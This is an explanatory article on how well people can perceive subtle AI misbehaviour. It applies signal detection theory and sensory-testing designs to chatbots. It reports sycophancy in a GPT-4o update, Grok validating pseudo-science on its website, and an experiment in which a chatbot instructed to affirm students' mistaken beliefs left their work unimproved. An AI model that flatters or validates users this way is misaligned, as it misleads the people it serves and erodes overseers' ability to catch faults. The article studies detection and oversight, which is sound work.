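# How Well Users Can Tell Apart AI Models That Differ in Subtle Misbehaviour

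## What counts as telling two models apart?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are apps that let people type messages to a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one small step at a time. Two models can write equally fluent and friendly answers even though one flatters its users more, makes more errors that nobody catches, or nudges people towards a product. Researchers can measure how often people notice. The methods are older than chatbots, and psychologists and food scientists developed them to test whether people can tell a louder tone from a softer one or a new biscuit recipe from the old.

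After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further by having people rate its answers, or pick the better of two, and adjusting it to write more of what they liked. People sometimes prefer agreement to correction, so this training can also teach sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user when that is not warranted. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI suspected that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped make an update to GPT-4o more sycophantic.

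### Models change, and answers vary

The model behind a chatbot's name changes over time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get and that the provider does not publicly disclose. None of the seven providers in their sample that run both a chatbot and a service for software developers discloses which dated version the chatbot is using at a given time. DeepSeek made ten releases in nineteen months under the same developer-facing model name, though it listed the releases in its notes.

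Providers can update a system without changing the language model itself, by altering the system prompt (standing instructions that users normally do not see), the safety filters, the search tools or the routing that decides which model gets which question. Users cannot separate the effects of these parts, so "model" is best taken to mean the whole system that produces the answer.

Users can also miss changes that were announced. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, OpenAI moved people who had chosen "Latest" in the menu to GPT-6 in October 2026, and by early December it had switched the same entry to GPT-6.2. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, old conversations continued with a newer model, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The same notes report that in January 2026 OpenAI unintentionally shortened the thinking time of users who had chosen the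 "Extended" setting, and that it restored the setting on 4 February.

A single model gives different answers to the same prompt. It builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one by a random draw weighted by the candidates' probabilities (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most probable candidate. At temperature zero the model should always pick that candidate, but *M-GATE* (2026) reports that some variation remains, mostly where two candidates score almost equally. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested this by repeatedly sending identical prompts to the small model gpt-4o-mini. Roughly a quarter of the runs gave distinct texts at temperature zero, and almost every run did at 0.7. The differences can be easy to see. In *LLMbench* (2026), one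 prompt to Gemini 2.0 Flash produced answers of 442, 409 and 368 words.

A user who gets a warm endorsement on Monday and a string of doubts on Tuesday may have been talking to the same model both times. To attribute a difference to the models, one has to know how much each model's answers vary from run to run. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, measured both kinds of difference through ordinary consumer apps. Twice a day for 30 days, five chatbot configurations scored the long-term effects of 40 decisions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. Two runs of the same configuration on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, while different models differed by 0.67 to 0.88. Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings differed by only 0.38, about as much as repeated runs at either setting. The gap between models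 is real but not many times larger than the noise, and a user comparing two answers has far less evidence than the 12,000 scores Vasilyev used to find it.

### Four abilities

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to put her whole pension into a café in a village that already has two. One chatbot calls the plan brave and offers to draft the menu. Another asks how many months she could pay the rent without customers. Providers work on this difference. Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* quotes OpenAI describing an update of its GPT-5.6 Sol model as one that "offers a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful".

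"Telling the two chatbots apart" could mean any of four things here.

| Ability | What the woman can do | Is there a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Tell that the chatbots differ, perhaps without knowing how | Yes |
| Naming | Say that one of them agrees with her too readily | Yes |
| Judging | Pick the chatbot that serves her worse | Yes, given a standard of what serves her |
| Preferring | Pick the chatbot she would rather go on using | No |

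Preference differs from the other three because liking the first chatbot better doesn't necessarily mean the woman has misperceived it. She may know that it is flattering her and still prefer it. Preference is also the easiest of the four to collect, since it takes only a click.

People can notice that a model behaves differently without being able to say what is different. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. The small group of ordinary users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with their preference over the testers' vague impression.

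Users' ratings can also differ between two models even when users can't say whether the model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people use face-recognition software to search for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, and each search ran at random on either a 2017 model or a clearly better one from 2021. From the second search on, participants said whether the model seemed the same as in the previous search. They were right 48.87% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Yet when they rated each search for accuracy on a scale from −100 to 100, they gave the newer model 33.62 on average and the older one 18.32. These are averages over some two thousand searches, so they don't show that any one participant had a usable impression of the difference. The models also returned pictures to compare, with no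 prose that could influence the ratings.

People who are told that two models differ may still misidentify the difference. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues let ten regular users of a photo-identification site switch openly between the same two models for two weeks. Seven mostly favoured the new one. Users gave contradictory explanations of how the models differed. One thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought the old one used a wider range of features. Some felt that the old model was slower, although both took equally long.

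Finally, people can prefer one thing to another even when the two are identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a classic experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one and explained their choice by differences in the stockings. Wu then ran a similar experiment with AI answers. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one from each. On a fifth of the trials, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected and said they had selected it. They failed to detect 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant, who had picked a careful explanation of why Lucifer is called "morning star", was then shown the cruder answer and praised it as "specific and accurate".

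This tests memory as much as perception, because the page did not show the two answers side by side. Some of the written reasons fitted the original choice, so people had kept some memory of it. Still, a recorded preference is poor evidence that the person clearly understood how the two answers differed.

### What makes misbehaviour subtle

Subtle misbehaviour is conduct that harms or misleads the user but is rare, conditional or hard to see in a single answer. Insulting users is misbehaviour but not subtle, because they can easily notice it. How subtle misbehaviour is depends on how often it occurs, under what conditions, and whether the user could check for it.

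Users may never see a rare fault. Suppose a chatbot endorses a ruinous plan in 2% of conversations and otherwise behaves well. Someone who has 30 conversations with it has about a 55% chance (0.98^30) of never seeing the fault. Most who do see it will see it only once, and random variation also produces the occasional strange answer. Across all the provider's conversations, the same rate amounts to 20,000 bad endorsements per million.

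Vasilyev's month of records contains a similar but harmless case. On five days in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral, for unknown reasons. The share of decisions it scored as zero, normally between 0.2% and 2.5%, rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other. Anyone who asked about a single decision on those days had at most a one-in-seven chance of getting a zero, and couldn't have known that zeros had been rarer the week before.

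Whether someone can see a fault depends on how and when they use the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tracked how highly Grok 4, a model from xAI, scored a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the website, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025, but two weeks later they had settled at 70 to 75, with no documented change of version. Through the API, which software developers use, the average stayed at 24.8. An auditor using the API would have seen a steady, fairly sceptical model while visitors to the website saw the piece validated.

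Whether a difference shows can also depend on the user. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's stored memories of a person made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect, so a colleague trying the same prompt may get a different answer just because ChatGPT has different memories of them. The material can matter too. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), a study of software that cleans up noisy recordings, listeners' success at telling versions apart ranged from 0.34 for some utterances to 1.0 for others. A few well-chosen prompts may likewise reveal a difference between two chatbots that look identical on everything else.

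The property people forget most easily is whether the user could check the answer. A user given a wrong train time finds out at the station. The café owner never finds out what would have happened if she had kept her pension, and if the café fails, she can blame the weather. Vasilyev points out that there is no reference answer at all for the long-run effect of a president's decision. Repeated use therefore teaches people whether a model gives correct train times, but very little about whether it gives good advice.

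Models also differ in harmless ways, which are often easier to see. When the French company Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chatbot in late September, the chatbot's comments on presidential decisions grew from about 31 to 90 characters, its scores became milder, and its stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. A user might well have noticed the longer comments and missed the change in the judgments. Users who notice that two models differ may therefore still have missed the difference that matters.

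### Two neighbouring questions

Much research tests whether readers can spot machine-written text. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 203 people saw pairs of online discussions, one by humans and one by a language model, and picked the human one 61% of the time. Other work measures how human a chatbot seems. In *HAL* (2026), 69 participants played a doctor, talked with two chatbots playing patients, and said which felt more like a person.

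Recognising machine prose is a different skill from telling two models apart, though the methods overlap. The woman with the café knows that both of her advisers are machines. She could be excellent at recognising machine prose and still not see which adviser is flattering her, and the flatterer may well be the one that feels more human.

### Why "nobody noticed" does not mean "no difference"

Getting few complaints after a provider changes a model does not show that the new version is as good as the old. Perhaps nobody compared the two versions, or people compared them on the wrong prompts, or each person saw too few answers for a rare fault to appear. Even a proper experiment in which participants do no better than guessing has only failed to find a difference. Showing that any difference is too small to matter requires an equivalence test, with the tolerable margin fixed in advance and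 enough participants to rule out anything larger.

In Mohanty and colleagues' face-recognition experiment, participants could not say when the model had changed, although the older model returned about 378 candidate pictures per search in the researchers' own benchmark and the newer one about 20. With the newer model, participants spent 16.7 seconds less on each search and found 62.64% of the correct matches, compared with 56.05% with the older one. The two models were therefore not equivalent for the participants, even though they could not tell them apart. This change was mildly for the better, but nothing in the result suggests that participants would have noticed a change for the worse.

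Statistics can find differences between models in text where a human reader would hardly look for them. In *Forty Questions* (2026), researchers asked ten language models, hidden behind random code names, up to 96 questions that call for one-word answers. They identified all ten by comparing the replies with profiles they had collected earlier. One-word answers don't show whether a model flatters or deceives, but they do show how distinct two seemingly similar models can be.

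Complaints that a model has changed are weak evidence that users can tell the difference. Participants reported a change in 57% of cases when the face-recognition model had changed and in about 62% when it had not. Most searches used a new portrait, so the results looked different whichever model was running, and people leaned towards answering "different". Signal detection theory separates this bias from sensitivity (d′), the ability to detect a real change, which was no better than zero in this experiment.

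## How do you measure whether people can perceive a difference?

Signal detection theory, which separated bias from sensitivity in the face-recognition experiment, starts from two rates. The hit rate is how often a judge reports something when it is there, and the false alarm rate is how often the judge reports it when it isn't. David Green and John Swets explained the theory in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). The usual handbook is Macmillan and Creelman's *Detection Theory: A User's Guide*, which they revised with Michael Hautus in 2021.

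### Two curves and a threshold

Suppose a reviewer reads a chatbot's feedback on people's business plans and has to flag the sycophantic answers. The reviewer forms an impression of how excessively agreeable each answer is. Sound answers mostly seem less so than sycophantic ones, but both kinds vary, because some plans deserve praise and some flattery is subtle. If we plot these impressions as two bell curves, one for each kind of answer, the curves overlap. The reviewer picks a cutoff and flags every answer above it. If the cutoff lies in the overlap, some sycophantic answers fall below it (misses) and some sound ones fall above it (false alarms).

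Two formulas describe the reviewer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The hit rate shows how far the threshold lies below the centre of the sycophantic curve, and the false alarm rate shows how far it lies above the centre of the sound curve. Adding these distances gives the gap between the two centres, d′, wherever the reviewer put the threshold. The criterion c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the centres. It is positive when the reviewer wants a lot of evidence before flagging and negative when the reviewer flags readily. For the face-recognition participants, with rates of 57% and 62%, d′ is −0.13 and c is −0.24.

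Suppose two reviewers, Ada and Ben, each read 100 sycophantic and 100 sound answers. Both flag 80 of the sycophantic ones, but Ada also flags 10 of the sound answers, while Ben flags 60. Ada's d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and her c is 0.22. Ben's d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, and his c is −0.55. Someone who counted only the hits would think them equally good. In real use, sycophantic answers would be rarer, so the difference in false alarms would matter more. If 20 answers in 1,000 were sycophantic, both would catch 16 of them, but Ada would raise 98 false alarms and Ben 588.

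A reviewer can also catch more errors without becoming more perceptive, by tolerating more false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical organisation whose reviewers have a d′ of 1.645. These reviewers catch 50% of errors if they tolerate false alarms on 5% of sound cases, and 78.9% if they tolerate them on 20%.

The best threshold depends on how common the fault is and on what each mistake costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard rule. A judge should flag an answer when the impression it makes is at least β* times as likely to come from a bad answer as from a good one, where

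β* = (share of good answers ÷ share of bad answers) × (value of passing a good answer + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

Suppose 2% of answers are bad and both kinds of mistake matter equally. Then β* is 49. A judge with a d′ of 1 would almost never see evidence that strong, and so would catch fewer than one bad answer in a thousand. Ada would catch 22%. If missing a bad answer is 49 times as bad as flagging a good one, the best threshold moves back to the midpoint, and the judge with a d′ of 1 catches 69%. So people who hardly ever complain about a chatbot may still be able to perceive its faults, but judge, correctly, that most answers that look slightly wrong are fine.

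Both formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. To check this, researchers ask judges how confident they are, calculate a hit rate and a false alarm rate for each level of confidence, and plot the z-values of the two rates against each other. If the slope differs from one, the assumption fails, and Gan and Gan advise using an index that allows for unequal widths. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) gives a typical slope of about 0.80 for human recognition memory, which means that people's impressions of things they have seen before vary more than their impressions of new things.

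Very small tests have a different problem. A reviewer who catches five out of five planted errors has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

### Comparing two things

Flagging involves one impression at a time, while a comparison involves two, both of which fluctuate. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions does not always prefer the same one. He concluded that a specimen's apparent excellence varies around a most common value. The more often people prefer specimen A to specimen B, the further A must lie above B on the scale of apparent excellence.

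In the simplest version of the law, which Thurstone called Case V, impressions of all specimens fluctuate equally and independently. The distance between two specimens, A and B, is then √2 × z(p), where p is the share of comparisons that A wins. The √2 is there because the difference between two impressions fluctuates more than either impression alone. The formula also works in reverse, so a distance of 1 predicts that A wins 76% of comparisons.

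This distance is the same quantity as d′ (Christensen, 2023, *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*). Food scientists write it as δ and have spent decades working out what score a given δ produces in each kind of test.

### The designs

| Design | What the judge gets | What the judge does | Chance | Correct at d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | One sample | Says whether it has the fault | 50% | 69% |
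| Two-item forced choice | One sample from each source | Says which has more of a named property | 50% | 76% |
| ABX | Samples of A and B, then an unknown X | Says whether X is A or B | 50% | 58% |
| Same-different | Two samples, from one source or from two | Says "same" or "different" | 50% | 56% at best |
| Triangle | Three samples, two from one source | Picks the odd one out | 33% | 42% |
| Tetrad | Four samples, two from each source | Sorts them into two pairs | 33% | 49% |

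The yes/no figure assumes a threshold at the midpoint and equal numbers of good and bad samples. The figures for ABX and same-different assume that the judge bases each answer on how different the samples seem.

Users who complain that their chatbot has got worse are in effect taking a yes/no test, with no comparison at hand and their own threshold for what counts as worse. Same-different tests have a threshold too, since each judge decides how big a gap counts as "different". The other designs in the table largely avoid relying on a personal threshold. In a forced choice, someone who always picks the left-hand sample will be right half the time if the experimenter shuffles the order. Shuffling matters because people can favour one position, as the shoppers in the stocking experiment strongly favoured the pair on the right.

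Judges must also give an answer even when they can't tell. For the triangle test, ASTM (2018), a standards organisation, has panels pick the odd sample even if they have to guess. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Tetrad Test* (2024) also doesn't allow the answer "no difference". Requiring a choice makes results comparable between people who readily report a difference and people who are more cautious. Studies of AI do not always follow this rule. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) measured whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. It let them answer "not sure" and then excluded those answers when calculating d′. The excluded cases were probably the harder ones, so the remaining answers may make people look more perceptive than they were.

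The tetrad standard also requires specific wording for the instruction: "Group the four samples into two groups of two based on similarity". It advises against asking for the two most similar samples, which is a different task. It also forbids asking afterwards which product the person prefers, because the grouping they have just made can influence the answer. Measuring preference requires a separate test. Chatbot comparisons often use a single click to record both whether people perceive a difference and which response they prefer.

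### One difference, many scores

A triangle test is hard because the judge has to compare how different the samples seem from one another. Two samples from the same source may, by chance, seem to differ more from each other than from the third, and then the judge picks the wrong one. In a forced choice, the judge knows what to look for and only has to pick the sample that has the most of it.

Judges do much better when they know which trait to look for. Suppose they see three samples, two from a sound chatbot and one from a sycophantic chatbot, with a d′ of 1 between the chatbots. They pick the odd one out correctly 42% of the time, but if they are asked which sample is the most sycophantic, they are right 63% of the time, by Christensen's formula for a three-item forced choice. The samples, the judges and the chance of a lucky guess are the same in both tests.

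A forced choice therefore measures what people can perceive after being told what to look for, but ordinary users aren't told. A triangle test is closer to their situation but less sensitive, especially to subtle differences. At a d′ of 0.5, people get 64% right in a forced choice, 14 points above chance, but 38% right in a tetrad test, less than 5 points above chance.

The hint may also distract reviewers from other differences. ASTM notes this risk when a panel is shown examples of a particular taint, although the examples make the panel better at detecting that taint. Reviewers who have just practised spotting flattery might well miss a wrong figure.

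Raw scores from different designs can't be compared. A score of 60% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36 in a forced choice but about 2 in a triangle test. Subtracting the lucky guesses doesn't help much. A common formula, (share correct − chance) ÷ (1 − chance), is meant to give the share of people who can really tell the difference, but at a d′ of 1 it yields 52% for a forced choice and 13% for a triangle test. The formula assumes that some people always notice the difference and the rest always guess, which Christensen considers almost always unreasonable.

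Converting every score to d′ should make results from different tests comparable. According to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Estimating Thurstonian Discriminal Distances* (2003), d′ is in theory independent of the method, so one can compare trained panels with consumers, or a triangle test with a forced choice. This holds only if people use the strategy the formula assumes. For example, a reader who always picks the longest answer as the odd one out isn't comparing the overall distances between answers.

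According to the tetrad standard, there is no consensus on what counts as a large d′. For risk-averse companies, it suggests treating values up to 0.5 as small and values above 1 as large. Those ranges are for consumer products such as biscuits and shampoo, where a mistake means losing a customer. A provider worried about a model that endorses ruinous plans would have to set its own ranges.

### What breaks when the product is a chatbot

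ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021), the international standard for the triangle test, permits the method "only if the products are homogeneous", as servings of soup from one pot are. Answers from one model don't meet this condition because they differ from run to run, even in length.

There are two ways to run a triangle test on two chatbots, and both fail. The first is to show one answer from the first model twice, alongside an answer from the second. Any reader can then pick the odd one out because the other two are identical, and could do so just as easily if the third text were another answer from the first model. The second is to generate three separate answers. All three then differ, and the reader has to guess which differences come from the model and which from random sampling.

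Random variation between answers adds to the variation in a judge's impressions of a single text, which lowers d′. If the two are equally large, the total spread grows by a factor of √2, so a d′ of 1 falls to 0.71 and the success rate in a forced choice falls from 76% to 69%.

Variation can also produce false discoveries. Suppose an experimenter generates one answer from each model and shows the pair to 300 people. Nearly all of them may agree that one answer is more flattering, which would look like strong statistical evidence of a difference between the models. But they have judged only one pair of answers, and another pair from the same models might reverse the result. Peh and colleagues face the same problem in tests of how well people work with AI, where each candidate sees only one sample of the AI's behaviour on each task. They treat the AI's randomness as a separate source of error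 and suggest measuring it by giving the model the same input many times.

People in a tetrad test may go back and taste a sample again. Readers can likewise reread a printed answer, which, unlike food, doesn't run out or leave an aftertaste. Live conversations can't be repeated this way, because asking the question again brings a new answer. Each user's next message also depends on the last reply, so no two people have the same conversation. Giving everyone a fixed transcript restores control, but it removes the person whose plan, memories and mood the chatbot was responding to. A stranger who reads the exchange about the café may notice flattery that the woman herself would miss.

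Some differences only build up over many turns. Each reply may look merely kind, but after twenty of them the woman has stopped mentioning the rent. The tetrad standard covers foods that change during testing, such as cereal with milk. It recommends serving the samples one after another, without going back, or choosing a different test. For chatbots, each sample has to be a whole conversation. Sorting four long conversations into pairs tests the judge's memory, so designs with one or two samples are more realistic.

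The two bell curves no longer describe the models when the fault is rare. For example, one model might flatter in 2% of its answers and otherwise behave exactly like the other. A judge who sees one answer from each model and recognises every flattering answer will still pick the right model in only 51% of forced choices, because 98% of the pairs contain no flattering answer and the judge has to guess. A study therefore has to state whether it measured how well judges spot bad answers or how well they tell the models apart.

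Side-by-side presentation may instead exaggerate the difference. Thurstone described simultaneous contrast, in which a specimen looks worse because a better one is next to it. A warm answer may look syrupy only because it is next to a blunt one, which most users would never see. Thurstone expected the effect to be slight for complex specimens such as handwriting, so it may also be small for prose.

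Thurstone also warned that going from one observer to a group is safe only if the group isn't split over particular features, and this warning seems more serious for sycophancy. Some readers enjoy warmth and others distrust it, so if half of a panel calls the warm chatbot better and half calls it worse, the average distance is zero even though every member noticed the difference. Asking which answer agrees more with the user avoids some of this problem, because panel members can pick the same answer even if they differ on whether agreeing with the user is good.

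Finally, an irrelevant cue can give the answer away. An early ABX device for audio equipment switched between components with relays, which caused a short delay. When a listener switched from A to X, there was no delay if X was A, so the listener could score perfectly without hearing any difference in the sound. The builders fixed this by inserting the same pause at every switch. Chatbots have many similar cues, including typing speed, bullet points, emoji and mentions of their maker. Removing them makes the test cleaner, but it also removes cues that users have in real life.

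### Remedies from food science

Food products can be uneven too, such as frozen dinners with several components or biscuits from different production runs. Aust and colleagues introduced the degree-of-difference test for such products in 1985. People rate how much two samples differ, rather than just saying whether they do. The European Sensory Network's *Guidelines for Consumer Testing* describe a typical scale that runs from "not at all different" to "extremely different". Some pairs combine the new product with the old one, and others combine two lots of the old one. Ratings of the second kind show how much difference people perceive when nothing has changed, so ratings of the first kind have to be higher to show that people perceive the change.

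The result can depend on which old lot serves as the reference. Pecore, Stoer and colleagues (2006), in *Degree of difference testing*, found that the original design may miss a new lot that is outside the normal range. They improved the design by pairing the new lot with each of several old ones.

The same logic applies well to AI models. A provider could collect several answers from the old model to each prompt, preferably on different days and from different accounts, since both can affect the answers. People would then rate how different the answers are in pairs of old answers and in pairs of one old and one new answer, without knowing which is which. If the old pairs averaged 4.1 on a ten-point scale and the mixed pairs 4.2, the new model would have added very little to the ordinary variation. Vasilyev's study of presidential decisions makes the same comparison between repeated runs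 and different models, using numerical scores instead of human ratings.

However, the test is poor at detecting small shifts, because the judge goes by the overall distance between answers, as in the triangle test, and a small shift barely changes that distance. If each model's answers vary along some quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the new model's average shifts by 0.5, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between two answers from the old model is √2, or 1.41. Between an answer from the old model and one from the new model, it is √(2 + 0.25), or 1.5, which is only 6% larger.

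When people rate the overall difference between two chatbot answers, their ratings will also reflect whatever they notice first, which is usually length and layout. Neither they nor the experimenter can tell from the test where the difference comes from or which version is worse. ESN's guidelines recommend descriptive scales for complex products. For chatbots, that probably means rating each answer on one named property, such as how far it goes along with the user. But naming the property reintroduces a hint about what to look for, which ordinary users don't get.

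The other remedy is to have each person judge more than once. ASTM advises against this wherever possible, because several judgments from one person are not independent. If it is unavoidable, ASTM wants everyone to make the same number of judgments. It is unavoidable with chatbots, because one judgment per person on one pair of answers gives too little information about either model. Each repetition should use a new prompt and newly generated answers, since a second reading of the same pair mostly tests whether the reader remembers the first. The analysis must then account for some people being consistently better than others, and Christensen describes statistical models for repeated tests that do so.

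With these changes, the tasting-panel method uses many prompts, several answers from each model to each prompt, whole conversations when a fault takes time to appear, and some pairs that compare the old model with itself, mixed in with the others. The most sensitive test is a forced choice, in which people pick the sample that shows more of a named property. When nobody knows what may have changed, a degree-of-difference rating, in which people rate how different the samples are, works better.

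### Scoring the people who check AI work

Researchers have recently begun to apply d′ to people who supervise AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating the search for inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, adopts this idea and distinguishes whether the cues to a problem are available to the overseer from whether the overseer can detect them. A low d′ can result from either problem. Training helps an inattentive reviewer, but not one who never sees the source that an answer misquotes.

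Peh and colleagues want to use d′ in a commercial test of how well people work with an AI assistant. Candidates get a draft that contains both unsupported and true statements, and correct what they think is wrong. Scoring only the errors they catch would reward people who distrust everything, so the test also counts the true statements they change, and the designers place true but surprising statements beside the errors. The designers first instructed the model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, but it did not comply in any of five runs and sometimes explained why, which revealed the trap. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied. So far, all the evidence on how the scoring works comes from simulated candidates.

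Gan and Gan rearrange the formula to find the d′ reviewers need to meet a target. Catching 90% of errors with false alarms on no more than 5% of sound cases takes a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. Ada, whose d′ is 2.12, would catch 68% of errors with the same limit on false alarms. Where natural errors are too rare to test people on, Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among already verified cases. They estimate that 100 faulty and 100 clean cases would be enough to measure a d′ of about 1.6 with a standard error of 0.25.

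This method can also show whether people make good use of an automated checker. If the person and the checker draw on independent evidence and the person combines it perfectly, their joint d′ squared equals the sum of their individual squared d′ values. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.645 and a checker with a d′ of 2.5 should therefore reach 2.99 together. A lower result means that the two sources overlap or that the reviewer isn't using the checker's evidence fully, perhaps by deferring to it even when it is wrong. As with any planted fault, the score covers only the kinds of error in the test, so reliably finding false citations doesn't show that someone can find flattery.

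*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) suggests why studies should report the criterion along with d′. In its experiment, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a certain theme was present. Some worked alone, while others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People in the three groups that saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes. Their criterion, c, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the group without AI, but neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion did not differ significantly.

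The participants were looking for themes among words, not faults in an AI's answers, and each made only 20 judgments. But a similar shift could matter a good deal when people check AI work. If reviewers become more willing to pass a draft because the assistant says it is fine, they will miss more errors even though their ability to see them hasn't changed, and a test that reports only d′ will show no change.

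## Do users notice when a chatbot is sycophantic?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which the same people used a more and a less sycophantic chatbot and then described any differences they noticed. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two short programs that trained machine-learning models, one to predict who has a high income and the other to predict the quality of wines. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts, and on average they got about three of five screening questions right.

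Each program contained four planted errors. The wine program, for instance, used measurements on very different scales without adjusting them. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with one chatbot. They then worked on the second program with the other chatbot. Bo and colleagues varied the order and did not tell the students that the chatbots differed.

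Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model first listed the misconceptions each message seemed to contain, and both chatbots received this list. The researchers instructed one chatbot to affirm the student's beliefs even if they were flawed, and never to correct them or hint at a better idea. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected the mistakes.

With the less sycophantic chatbot, the students closed on average 49% of the gap between the faulty model's score and a fully repaired model's score. With the sycophantic chatbot they closed 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They asked both chatbots a similar share of mistaken questions and relied on both about equally often, so the quality of the advice probably made the difference.

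### What the students noticed

In an interview at the end, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Five had noticed something unrelated to sycophancy, such as the formatting, the tone or the depth of the explanations. The other seven said one chatbot agreed more, reinforced their ideas or offered no alternatives.

Bo and colleagues add the first two groups together and, in their summary, describe the resulting 71% as people who detected no difference. In their own breakdown, 50% reported no difference, and 71% is the share who did not name sycophancy or anything like it. Both figures are rough because they come from only 24 students. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, is about 51% to 85% for the share who did not name sycophancy and about 31% to 69% for the share who reported no difference.

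Even the 50% figure may overstate how many students perceived nothing. Many who first said the chatbots were the same named some differences when the interviewer asked them to think harder. Others had noticed a difference but blamed themselves for it. One student thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because their own questions were uninformed. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because the student hadn't asked for any. A third said the sycophantic chatbot "just validated my ideas", but added that their prompts could have been the reason.

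These doubts were reasonable, since the two programs had different faults and the students asked the two chatbots different things. Students who weren't sure what they had seen may also have said they saw nothing, as in a yes/no test. The experiment therefore shows how many students reported sycophancy unprompted, as ordinary users would have to, but not how many could have picked out the sycophantic chatbot if asked.

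The students' ratings only weakly reflected the difference between the two chatbots. On seven-point scales, they rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. They rated the less sycophantic one higher for helping them consider alternative ideas, and with it they felt more engaged and believed that their model had improved more. But none of these three differences would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing eight ratings. The students could also see their model's scores on the screen, so they could tell that it had improved without judging the chatbot.

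### Why noticing takes the knowledge the user lacks

Bo and colleagues designed the chatbots to differ only when the student was mistaken. To check this, they had GPT-4o compare the two chatbots' answers without being told which was which. For 80 questions that contained a misconception, it picked the sycophantic chatbot as the more validating 90% of the time. For 80 open questions without a misconception, such as what a certain setting does, it picked the sycophantic chatbot 55% of the time and the other 43%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A student whose questions contained no misconceptions would therefore have seen almost no difference between the chatbots.

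When the student is mistaken, one chatbot agrees and the other objects, and both sound competent. To recognise that the agreement is unwarranted, the student would have to know that the belief is false, and a student who knew that would not have held it. One student said that wrong information is easy to spot for someone who knows the field, but that "in this experience, I can't really tell".

Overconfidence makes this worse. Suppose a student is right about 60% of the time but expects to be right 90% of the time, and a chatbot agrees with ten of their ideas in a row. An honest chatbot would do that with probability 0.6^10, or 0.6%, so the run of agreement is about 165 times as likely to come from a chatbot that always agrees, which is strong evidence of sycophancy. But the student will put the probability at 0.9^10, or 35%, and so will think the run is less than three times as likely to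 come from a sycophantic chatbot. If an honest chatbot instead rejects four of the ten ideas, the student, who expected it to reject one, will find it odder than the sycophantic chatbot.

One student did not believe that the first program's model was overfitting, which means fitting its training data too closely to work well on new data. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot low for reliability because it had insisted on a problem that the student still didn't believe existed.

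Someone with the knowledge the students lacked could see the difference. Bo and colleagues asked one outside expert in machine learning to compare some of the same pairs of answers. On questions with a misconception, the expert found the sycophantic chatbot more validating in 77% of cases, the other more validating in 3%, and the two equal in the rest. Splitting the ties evenly gives 87% in a forced choice, or a d′ of about 1.6. The expert also found the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate in 83% of cases and the sycophantic one in 7%. These results come from a single judge and a small set of questions. The expert also saw the answers side by side and knew what to look for. The students had neither advantage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge.

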